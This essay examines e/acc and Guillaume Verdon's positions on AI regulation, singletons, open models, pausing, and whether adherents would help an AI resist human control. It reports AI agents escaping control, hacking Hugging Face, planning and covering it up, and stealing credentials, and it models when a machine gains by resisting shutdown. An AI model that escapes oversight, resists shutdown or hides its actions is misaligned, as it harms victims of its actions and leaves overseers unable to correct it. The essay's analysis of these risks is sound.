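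There is little evidence that e/acc increased the number of successionists. Moravec and Page came long before it. An article in Tech Policy Press dates the view's popularity in Silicon Valley to the past decade and cites the technologist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. In a June 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun includes the wish to build a worthy successor among the motives of people developing AI. These reports suggest that the view has a following inside the industry, but none of them measures its size or traces it to e/acc. Faggella told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that the cause is not popular.

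Vox also says e/acc wants advanced AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity". That goes beyond what Verdon has said, and it is wrong about Andreessen, whom the article lists as a supporter.

Some successionists would reject the label. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term hides a much larger group, who want transformed versions of themselves, rather than separate AI systems, to replace our species. Verdon is close to this group because he hopes people will merge with machines, although he would also let others stay biological. Torres is right that a world of uploaded billionaires could be as empty of ordinary humans as a world of robots. But the distinction matters for whether e/accs would hand power to an AI, because a person who wants to *become* the superior intelligence has a reason to refuse to be ruled by one.

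People can also accept a handover to AI without holding any of these creeds. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but couldn't see any other option once superintelligence arrived, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. He sounds closer to Verdon, who is at peace with what he thinks nobody can prevent, than to Faggella, who wants people to choose their successor.

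## Whose control over AI does it oppose?

Verdon opposes most proposed rules for AI, but the texts don't reject all human control over it. "Control over AI" can mean an owner's control over a system, a state's control over the companies that build AI, or a world body's control over all computing. An AI could also control people, and an AI that ruled humanity permanently, however kindly, is close to what Verdon fears most.

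### Owners, states, a world body and the machine

Verdon told Manifold that he wants everyone to have a personal AI "that they own and control", which keeps learning and acts as an extension of its user. He objects to relying on a model that a company's committee controls, because the committee can quietly steer what users believe. He accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of sabotaging what its Fable model tells people about machine learning, though he gave few details.

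He rejects most state control of AI. Governments are the last institutions he wants in charge of it, because a badly run government, unlike a badly run company, doesn't go out of business. In a side note to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders suggest making governments compete too, by creating many "network states", communities with different rules that would compete for members and money.

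Verdon told Manifold that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but that no current proposal has the right scope and that it is best to have none until people understand how the technology works. Yet some regulation would help people understand it, such as rules requiring companies to test their models and publish the results.

Verdon rejects control by a world body without any such qualification. Hsu, his interviewer, reasoned that if Singapore stayed out of an agreement and kept building AI, it would win, so limits on AI would need an authority over the whole planet. Whoever ran that authority, Hsu said, could control everyone else. Verdon added that it would have to police "every ounce of compute" and ban whole branches of knowledge. He said he would rather die, or move to Mars with Elon Musk, than accept the result, a world government ruling through one AI.

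This reasoning overlooks arrangements that fall well short of a world government. Most countries accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear material and still govern themselves. Training the most capable AI models currently takes enormous data centres of specialised chips, so inspectors wouldn't need to search basements. Verdon's own chips could change that. If they did the same job with a ten-thousandth of the energy, a 100-megawatt data centre would need only 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight American homes. Policing computers that small would be as intrusive as he fears.

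E/acc opposes rule by a single AI more clearly than it opposes rule by AIs in general. Verdon rejects such a "singleton", which he compares to a parasite. The texts are vaguer about many AI systems that together have more power than humans. The 2022 notes predict that higher forms of intelligence will do better than lower ones, and they set no limit on how much authority the higher forms should gain.

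### The case against a single centre

The founders first argue that planners know too little. They write that society is a chaotic system, but officials rely on "low-order models", which track the direct effects of a rule and perhaps the first reactions to it. For example, in 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Within a year, OpenAI had shown that a model could also improve by computing for longer before it answered, which made the size of the training run a poorer guide to its abilities.

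Companies can be ignorant too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that the firms building AI do not fully control it. One of his examples was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The argument about knowledge is strongest against detailed instructions, which is why Verdon can accept a body like the Federal Reserve. A single limit on how fast the largest training runs may grow would contain about as little information as an interest rate, so by his own reasoning it should be easier to accept than a thousand-page rulebook.

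His second argument is that someone can capture a single centre. The notes warn about "corruption of root nodes", where root nodes are the few offices at the top of a hierarchy on which everything below depends. Verdon told Manifold that he thinks Amodei is a good person, but that concentrated power attracts people who aren't, and one of them could take over the company. He also cited Anthropic's dispute with the US government. As he tells it, Anthropic lost control of its model, which others used for warfare against its wishes, and its other customers then lost access.

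Andreessen has described a similar danger from the state. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account of meetings in which Biden's officials told him not to fund AI start-ups, because two or three big companies would work closely with the government. This is his own account, and he said he was paraphrasing part of it. He and Horowitz then backed Trump, whose government later restricted AI models itself. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, concludes that the two investors really wanted access and power. Whatever their motives, the episode supports the general warning that a friendly government may not stay friendly.

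Spreading power out reduces one danger and increases another. Suppose that any organisation with very powerful AI has a 10% chance of falling into bad hands. With ten such organisations, and independent risks, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

This protects very well against someone who needs to capture everything to rule, but poorly against a weapon that one group could use alone.

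The third argument is about discovery. Computer scientists distinguish exploitation, using the best option found so far, from exploration, trying others. Someone who always eats at their favourite restaurant never finds a better one. Verdon says doomers want to remove variety because uncertainty makes them anxious, and that this would leave only exploitation. Markets lead many people to try different things, and he offers his own chips as an example of a gamble somebody had to take.

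The history of science gives this decent support, though Fisher's theorem doesn't establish it. Katalin Karikó struggled for years to get funding for research on messenger RNA, which later made the Covid vaccines possible. If one committee had decided what every laboratory could study, it might well have stopped her.

### Open models and many rivals

Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because the side with stronger AI could predict how the other thinks and so manipulate or dominate it. He therefore wants capable AI to spread as widely as possible, and sees open-source models as an imperfect way to achieve this. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and keep using it even if the developer later withdraws it.

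He wants the law to protect this. He told Manifold that the First Amendment should cover "synthetic speech" and that there should be a Second Amendment for AI computing power, an idea he had discussed with Reason in 2024. He said that not everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap between citizens and the centre should be smaller. He also advises people who worry about the future to contribute to open source or join a smaller laboratory.

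He fears that governments will otherwise merge with their leading AI companies until each country has one dominant AI, and that these AIs will fight each other. He thinks many smaller systems would have no reason to clash on that scale. He dislikes comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons, which he regards as purely destructive. Intelligence can also repair things, so his answer to a malicious AI is a better AI that strengthens computer networks and other systems against attack.

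Competition, Verdon's remedy for rule by one AI, might still cause humans to lose power to many AIs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI risk, makes this objection in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He argues that even if every superintelligence did what its owner meant, humans would be outcompeted once superintelligences competed for resources. A firm whose manager insisted on approving every decision would lose to a firm that let its AI decide in milliseconds. Each owner could keep the legal right to overrule the AI but be unable to use it without falling behind competitors.

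He also expects customers to reward AI that serves them well. Mowshowitz counters with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o flattered its users so much that some still demand its return, and people used o3 despite its lies because it was the best reasoning model available. Two products don't settle how markets treat bad behaviour, but they show that people will knowingly put up with some of it for a cleverer or more pleasant model.

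The problem of the single bad actor is most serious with open weights, because nobody can recall a published model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would impose safety duties on large developers and create an emergency shutdown power. He argues that no law can both guarantee everyone's freedom to publish any open model and prevent catastrophes such as major cyberattacks. He is right about models capable of causing a catastrophe, but the two aims don't conflict for weaker ones, so the practical dispute is about how capable a model must be to pose that danger and who decides.

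### Is Anthropic building a singleton?

Verdon told Manifold that Anthropic is "obsessed with singleton AI" and seems close to creating one. He traces this to effective altruism and says the company wants the world to match its own model of the future, even though there is no market demand for such a machine.

The public evidence for this is thin. An AI company can lead without its model being a singleton, and Alberto describes two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as dominating the frontier. The claim about the market is also doubtful. Karpf, who does not admire Amodei, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and had two profitable quarters in a row, so customers evidently want what it sells.

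According to *AI #196*, from November 2026, many critics make a related accusation, that Anthropic's plan is "Handoverism", or giving power to AI systems. Mowshowitz disagrees and says the company has no plan. If he is right, Verdon is mistaken about its intentions, but that won't much reassure people who fear a singleton, because a company could create one without meaning to.

### Keeping the variety and avoiding ruin

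Hsu told Verdon that he expected doomers to reply that they would accept as much variety as they could get, provided the risk of things going very badly for humans was as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade". He said that disruptive inventions are also extreme events, so a society that suppresses extremes loses the good ones too. He added that such a society becomes rigid and fails when conditions change.

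People often reduce risk by limiting only their losses. Verdon would be right if the only way to reduce it were to make every bet smaller, which shrinks gains as well. Investors in San Francisco's start-up scene, which he praises for its variety, have this protection. Someone who puts $100,000 into each of a hundred companies can't lose more than that on any one of them, while a single success may pay for all the failures.

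Suppose a project's value $X$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the investor can walk away from any loss. The average gain is then

$$E[\max(X,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

If the projects become twice as variable, the average gain doubles. If the investor also has to bear the losses, the average gain is zero however variable the projects are. Greater variability helps in this example because the investor's losses are limited, but humanity would bear the full loss from its own extinction.

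Verdon has a point about imperfect rules, but whether the trade he calls impossible can work depends on how good the safety test is. If 1,000 AI projects include ten breakthroughs and one catastrophe, a test that stops 90% of catastrophes and wrongly stops 5% of everything else will block half a breakthrough on average and remove nine-tenths of the danger. A test that stops half of everything will block five breakthroughs on average and still miss the catastrophe half the time.

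Repeated risks are harder on his position. If each round of AI development has a probability $p$ of causing irreversible ruin, the chance of surviving $n$ rounds is

$$S = (1-p)^n.$$

With a 1% risk per round, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With a risk of 0.1%, it is about 90%.

Suppose a bold civilisation grows by 10% a round and runs the 1% risk, while a careful one grows by 5% and runs the 0.1% risk. If they survive 100 rounds, the bold one will be about 13,800 times its original size and the careful one about 130 times. Counting ruin as zero, the bold one still has the higher average, at roughly 5,000 times its original size against 120. Somebody who only wanted to maximise expected growth should choose the bold one.

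Verdon's newer goal, however, is persistence, which means keeping civilisation together for as long as possible. By that standard the careful civilisation is far better, because ruin comes after 1,000 rounds on average instead of 100. The goal therefore favours avoiding ruin, even if that means giving up a lot of growth. He told Manifold that investors who take "calculated risks" see their wealth compound, but an investor who stakes everything on each bet will eventually go broke.

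The example assumes that caution has no dangers of its own, which Verdon would deny. He mentions asteroids, but an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so waiting a century adds a risk of about one in a million. The risk of tyranny is a much stronger objection. Powers created to control AI might help bring about a permanent dictatorship, which would be as irreversible as an AI disaster. If safety rules cut the risk of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.1% a round but added a 0.5% risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk would still fall to about 0.6%. If they added a 2% risk, they would do more harm than good.

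Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who cares about persistence has to estimate both dangers and has good reason to look for protections that don't concentrate power.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin tried to find such protections in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which proposed d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that can be mathematically proven secure. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped its people govern themselves without a powerful central government.

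Better defences would make open models less dangerous. A 65% chance that at least one of ten organisations falls into bad hands is also less worrying if everyone else can withstand what that organisation does. Verdon, too, wants AI to strengthen vulnerable systems, but he mostly leaves the direction of progress to markets. Markets tend to supply too little defence of this kind because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, such as the grandparents of pupils whose school filters its air.

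Buterin went further in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so officials couldn't exempt a favoured company. This would be a limited form of the worldwide control that Verdon rejects, with a safeguard against the favouritism he fears.

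The two men debated in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an episode that Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted on 9 April 2026. Its listed subjects are whether people can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source affects who benefits. Both men fear concentrated power. Buterin would accept some coordinated restraint to prevent a disaster, which makes d/acc a middle position.

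### The 2026 dispute over pausing

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building AI wanted the option of slowing it down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, another post by Mowshowitz, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted the world to prepare for a slowdown and weren't asking for one immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

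The letter is directly relevant to Verdon's objection that America and China would secretly break a pause, since tools for pacing AI would have to include ways to detect cheating. He could reply that such tools will never be reliable, or that they would help run the world government he fears. Andreessen's firm has also given opponents of a pause a platform. Its podcast includes an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*, with Eddy Lazzarin, who hosted the debate with Buterin.

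On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually seeking an agreement that included China. He also wanted relief from competition law so that the companies could coordinate. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected industry responses. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were broadly supportive. The round-up has no response from Verdon, Andreessen or Garry Tan. Musk, whom Verdon had praised two months earlier for bringing balance to the AI industry, wrote that "Dario is right".

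David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the argument closest to e/acc's, though he did not claim to speak for the movement. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that they need nobody's permission because they lead the field, and he accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Sacks accepts that owners may restrain their own systems, but he objects to them restraining each other by agreement or asking the state to restrain their competitors.

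The employees wrote in their letter that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is an answer to Sacks. He would reply that two companies so far ahead of the rest can slow down and still stay ahead. That is plausible for a few months, but becomes less so as others catch up.

People can distrust the leading companies without accepting e/acc's conclusion. Karpf distrusts them too, so he objects to letting the industry police itself and wants regulation to change what companies find profitable. People can also want fast progress and still support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A project that rushes past its faults often has to stop later to fix them.

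Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Both reactions support Verdon's doubts about a treaty. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither Extropic nor Andreessen's firm signed it. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the state little of the power over developers that e/acc opposes.

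Binding legislation would be a clearer test of what e/acc will accept. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second part of his essay, with five things he thinks an AI law must include. Verdon has said he might accept some regulation if it had the right scope, and he could now say which of the five he would support.

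## Would its adherents side with an AI against human control?

Someone who lobbies against an AI law isn't helping any machine to disobey. Siding with an AI means knowingly helping an AI system to resist the people entitled to control it, and a dislike of regulation is no proof of readiness to do that. Four kinds of act often get mixed up in arguments about e/acc:

1. opposing laws that regulate AI;
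2. opposing an order to shut AI systems down, whether in court or by ignoring it;
3. campaigning for machines to have rights or to go on existing;
4. knowingly helping a system that is resisting its operators.

Only the fourth is siding with an AI. Animal rights activists divide along a similar line, with some asking a parliament to ban mink farms and others opening the cages at night. A campaign for machine rights openly tries to change who is entitled to control a machine. If a legislature gave an AI system the right to refuse deletion, its owner could no longer legally delete it, and a lawyer who defended the system in court would be upholding the law.

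### What adherents have done

Plenty of evidence, including Verdon's interviews and a16z's podcasts, shows that e/acc's leaders oppose regulation. The only evidence of how they would respond to a shutdown order is what they have said, because no government has yet ordered all advanced AI to stop.

Verdon comes close to campaigning for machine rights when he asks for constitutional protection of "synthetic speech", but he wants it to protect people. He fears that without it a central authority could prescribe what they think.

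Guive Assadi has discussed a more direct proposal, property rights for AI systems. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he and Filan discuss whether property would give AI systems an incentive to behave well, and whether human property would survive alongside theirs. Filan doesn't introduce him as an e/acc. People can also favour such rights for the sake of human safety, since an AI that owns property has something to lose by breaking the law.

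Nothing in the founders' texts, Verdon's interview with Manifold or the reporting on the AI escapes of 2026 shows an adherent knowingly helping an AI system resist its operators. Anyone who did so would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody has.

Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* calls e/acc an important part of the thinking behind DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration, though it says DOGE had many overlapping causes. The project tried to use AI agents for a variety of tasks, often very badly. Even if the essay is right about e/acc, the machines were supposed to carry out a leader's programme more faithfully than civil servants did. They would have strengthened some people's control over others without giving any AI system power of its own.

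No known survey has asked e/acc adherents whether they would ignore a shutdown order or help an escaped system. The 2023 surveys of people with the e/acc tag asked whether they would accept human extinction, but someone can accept that outcome without working toward it.

### Verdon on machines that want to persist

Verdon has proposed that humans and machines accommodate each other, but he didn't say that people should give up the power to switch machines off. Hsu had asked him about people who think nothing could compensate them for the end of humanity. Verdon replied that he expected a serious debate soon about whether machines are conscious, especially as AI systems acquire a lasting existence. People could then think about aligning interests between man and machine "in both directions". He noted that there was already a lot of talk about aligning machines to human will, and said he was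 also interested in how to align "humans and our culture" with the persistence of machines. Without the rest of his answer, that last remark sounds like a promise to take the machines' side.

Verdon then told Manifold that today's systems have little or no interest in their own survival. He compared them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. They start up, read their notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He feared that if machines come to care about surviving, people who want to unplug them and bomb the data centres will make enemies of them. He called this "hyperstitioning a war between man and machine" and said he was trying to avoid it. He didn't say which side he would take if the war came.

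The warning contains a sound idea. Take a machine that wants to keep running. If it obeys its operators, they will delete it with probability $q$. If it resists, it survives with probability $s$. Resistance gives it the better chance when

$$s > 1 - q.$$

If $q$, the chance that the operators delete the machine, is 60%, the machine does better by resisting once its chance of success exceeds 40%. If the operators can convincingly promise to lower $q$ to 10%, it needs a chance above 90%. Threats therefore make conflict more likely. But the operators can also lower $s$, the chance that resistance succeeds. If $s$ is 1%, the machine does better by obeying even when $q$ is 98%. Good security and good treatment both help prevent conflict, but Verdon's warning covers only treatment.

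Verdon also accuses doomers of projecting human greed and fear on to machines. But AI safety researchers argue, without assuming either, that a system with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't finish the task otherwise. His own theory supports a similar conclusion. In the same interview, he said that every system does things that maximise its persistence, and he used this to explain why an AI company might bias its model's answers. If he is right about every system, lifelike machines will tend to resist shutdown whether or not anyone threatens them.

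Verdon hopes for symbiosis, in which people and machines improve each other. Biological symbiosis can be very unequal. Our cells and their mitochondria depend on each other, but the mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently, have lost most of their genes and can't leave. Humans who lived inside a machine civilisation on similar terms would be symbiotic with it but would control nothing. Verdon's account of symbiosis doesn't include an off switch, and he doesn't say who would hold one.

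Later in the interview, Hsu said that humanity would give up enormous gains if it never allowed a superintelligence to exist that could threaten it. Verdon replied, "That's right." He therefore seems willing to let people build machines they might fail to control. Accepting that risk is different from helping a machine defeat human control.

He may have said more elsewhere. The original broadcast of his debate with Buterin, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, has a chapter of about 18 minutes on autonomous agents and artificial life.

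### If a state ordered all advanced AI to shut down

An order to shut down an AI system would stop the process that e/acc aims to speed up, so the creed gives adherents a strong reason to oppose it. Verdon's newer standard of persistence allows an exception if the system were about to cause irreversible ruin, because shutting it down would help civilisation to last. The creed leaves open how much evidence of that danger an adherent should demand first.

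Hsu brought up *Dune*, Frank Herbert's science fiction series, which is set after humanity fought a "Butlerian Jihad" against thinking machines and banned building more. Hsu asked whether doomers want a world in which a young man who experiments with AI in his basement gets the death penalty. "Practically, yeah," Verdon replied, and said that some of them were calling for a Butlerian Jihad. Few people who want AI regulation would accept that description of their views, but it helps explain why Verdon reacts so strongly to talk of a ban.

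Verdon's most defiant remarks are narrower than they might seem out of context. When he said there would always be "a rebellious group somewhere", he was predicting that a worldwide ban would fail, and he didn't say he would join the group. When he said he would rather die, he was talking about a world government that ruled through a single AI, which is far more extreme than a court order to close some data centres. John Greer, who collaborated on the interview for the documentary *Machine God*, asked him whether he would want China to keep going if the United States paused. Verdon answered that neither country would really pause, which left open what he would want.

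The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, includes an emergency shutdown power that shows what a more limited measure might look like. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce the law. Mowshowitz worries that nobody else could enforce it if this official had no interest in doing so. An e/acc would be more likely to worry that the official would enforce it too eagerly.

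We can only guess how adherents would respond to an actual government order. A start-up would probably go to court, because open defiance could lose it customers and investors. An individual might keep running a forbidden model at home. This would be illegal, but if the model obeyed him, he would be defending his own control over it against the state's. He would be siding with the AI only if he knowingly helped a model that was itself resisting the people entitled to stop it.

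Adherents could weaken human control without siding with an AI. On Manifold, Verdon praised decentralised systems because, if someone "decapitates" one cell, another grows and overtakes it. He was thinking of corrupt people who seize the centre of a company or government. But a government with good reason to stop a dangerous model would face the same difficulty if thousands of people already had copies.

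### If one AI tried to seize power

Verdon's hostility to a singleton should lead him to fight such an AI. The nightmare he described to Hsu involved a government as well as a machine, but his objections would apply equally to an AI acting alone.

The slogan "accelerate or die" could lead an adherent to side with an AI against human control. If the AI looked certain to win, a follower who cared only about being on the winning side might help it.

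It would be a risky bet. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI succeeds, $k$ the chance that it then rewards its helpers, $B$ the value of the reward and $C$ the cost of punishment if it fails. Helping has a positive expected payoff only if

$$pkB > (1-p)C.$$

If the reward and the punishment are equally large and the AI has a 60% chance of success, helping it is worthwhile only if $k$, the chance that it keeps its promise after winning, is more than two-thirds. Yet an AI that had already won would have little need of its helpers, and they would have no court to enforce the bargain. An adherent who wants his family or company to persist should be wary of such an offer even if he has no moral objection to it.

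The choice gets harder when two powers are trying to dominate. If a government were merging with its leading AI company, as Verdon fears, and a rival AI system offered to stop them and restore competition, an adherent might help the rival, believing this would prevent a singleton. People have often backed one strongman to get rid of another. Under Verdon's principles, the adherent should oppose both powers, but those principles are less useful if he thinks one of the two is bound to win.

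Adherents' complacency may be a bigger danger than their treachery. Verdon told Manifold that some people assume an AI smarter than they are must take over the world, because they think they could do it themselves if they were slightly smarter. He called this egocentric. He has a point, since intelligence alone doesn't supply military force or money. But someone who thinks the idea of AI takeover comes from human vanity might be slow to notice a real attempt and go on opposing restrictions that would have stopped it.

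### If a company's system escaped its owner

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, investigators reported in August that a "swarm" of some 1,200 agents had used message boards they had built for themselves to plan the hack and attempts to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its agents had hacked other companies, and Meta disclosed one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the August report, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

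Searches found no response to the incident from Verdon or anyone else speaking for e/acc. Verdon had recorded his interview with Hsu before the incident became public. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says that roon, the OpenAI researcher who had argued with Verdon about singletons, "seems spooked". Roon doesn't speak for e/acc, but his reaction suggests that an escape can alarm an enthusiast who works on AI.

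The chip maker Nvidia responded in line with Verdon's ideas by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations that promised to share open tools for protecting software and agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces the alliance to frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models against the attackers and had turned to Chinese ones. That is good evidence for Verdon's view that defenders need capable AI too, and in this case the open models helped people resist the agents.

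The creed itself is more ambiguous about an escaped system. Verdon accepts that purely synthetic life will exist, and an adherent could admire a system that kept itself running outside its owner's reach as an early example. But such a system would probably be using other people's computers, and Verdon wants people to own and control their machines. Hugging Face, the victim, also hosts the sort of open models that he wants more people to use, which gives e/accs a reason to sympathise with it.

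Verdon might mostly blame the developer for an escape. He told Manifold that Anthropic had brought the trouble with its Mythos and Fable models on itself by obsessing over cybersecurity and bad outcomes. He could say the same about any laboratory that tests its agents' ability to hack. Such tests can create risks, as the summer's incidents showed, but a company that skips them might unknowingly release a model that is good at hacking. Even if the company is to blame for an escape, outsiders would still have to decide whether to help it regain control.

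Some adherents might be tempted to run an escaped model out of curiosity or dislike of the company that lost it. If they knew the company was trying to stop the model and helped it keep running anyway, they would be siding with an AI, even if they had never thought about thermodynamics. Running a model that its developer chose to publish is different, because nobody is trying to get it back.

### If an AI asked not to be deleted

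Verdon's ethics of persistence looks most favourable to a machine that asks to survive. He wants a "substrate-agnostic" morality, and he thinks people should listen to what AI systems say. An adherent who believed a system was conscious would have to take its request to survive seriously.

But Verdon doesn't think everything should last forever. When Greer asked him about uploading himself, he said that his "brain's program doesn't need to live forever either". He therefore seems unlikely to demand permanence for every old AI model, and his belief in adaptation gives him a reason to let new systems replace old ones.

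In the closing quick-fire round, Verdon named *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a possible favourite film. In it a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, then says it is afraid and pleads with the surviving astronaut as he disconnects it. Greer pointed out that the AI in the film "did not go very well". Verdon answered that the film had got him into science fiction, but soon decided he preferred *Interstellar*. His taste in films reveals little about his views on deletion, but the scene does show why a plea from a machine that has just killed people is hard to interpret. A language model has learned from many such scenes, so it could produce a moving plea whether or not it felt or wanted anything.

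Distinguishing between stopping a system and destroying it would remove some of the conflict. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Its owner could switch it off, keep the file and decide later whether to run it again. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A campaigner could ask for this without reducing the owner's control, but demanding that the model keep running would take some of that control away.

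People can want a model to survive without sharing e/acc's philosophy, as the users who demanded GPT-4o's return showed. An adherent might support a similar campaign, but secretly copying a model against its owner's wishes would take much more commitment. I suspect anyone who did this would act out of affection for that particular model, and Verdon's impartial talk about matter and information does little to encourage such affection.

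### Would the creed move anyone to do it?

The founders' indifference to what minds are made of removes one objection to helping an AI against humans, but it doesn't give adherents a reason to help. An adherent would also have to think that the particular AI system deserved to prevail over the people trying to control it, which doesn't follow from that indifference.

Trust in the process doesn't settle the question either, because engineers who switch off a faulty AI system are part of the process. If people select among AI systems, as Verdon told Fridman, switching one off is one way they do it. Still, someone who thinks that progress has a destination may come to see every off switch as an obstruction. The founders' language about the "will of the universe" makes that mistake easier, because it lets people imagine that the universe favors the machine over the engineer.

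Hostility to a singleton is the creed's strongest reason for refusing to help an AI. It applies best to a powerful system trying to rule, and much less to a weak one that seems to be trying only to survive. People who dislike concentrated power might even sympathize with a small AI system escaping a large company, though that system could later gain power by copying itself.

Adherents have self-interested reasons not to side with an AI. Verdon told Manifold that he is working towards American citizenship, and he runs a company that needs investors, suppliers and customers. Knowingly helping a rogue system would put both at risk. Escapes also hurt his political cause by making regulation more popular. The Nation concluded from the summer's incidents that governments should "regulate aggressively", the result e/acc most wants to avoid.

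Businesses also have a commercial reason to want obedient AI, since an agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product, however clever it is. The page for Verdon's interview on Manifold carries a job advertisement from Mechanize, which offers $500,000 for an engineer to build tests that catch misaligned behaviour and $300,000 for someone to invent puzzles that AI models can't yet solve.

Commercial stakes can also tempt a company to play down a loss of control. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and had tried to steal credentials. The Nation reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident but called the agents' actions "benign". A company that wrongly convinced itself that its agents' actions were harmless might give a dangerous system more time, but it wouldn't be knowingly helping the system resist human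 control.

Most people who use the e/acc label also have little invested in it. Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* described Beff Jezos as an "anonymous tech positivity account", and the outlet's founder, Mike Solana, has called e/acc a funny meme and not even a movement. Solana's description understates what e/acc's founders wrote, but it may fit how many people use the label. Few people who adopted it as a joke would risk prison for it.

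Because the label is so loose, it is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Someone who uses it could still be a committed believer, and a single employee with the right access might be enough to help a system escape. That employee might be an e/acc, a successionist, a lonely chatbot user or someone taking a bribe. A laboratory could protect itself against all of them, without examining their beliefs, by limiting who can copy its models or change its security settings.
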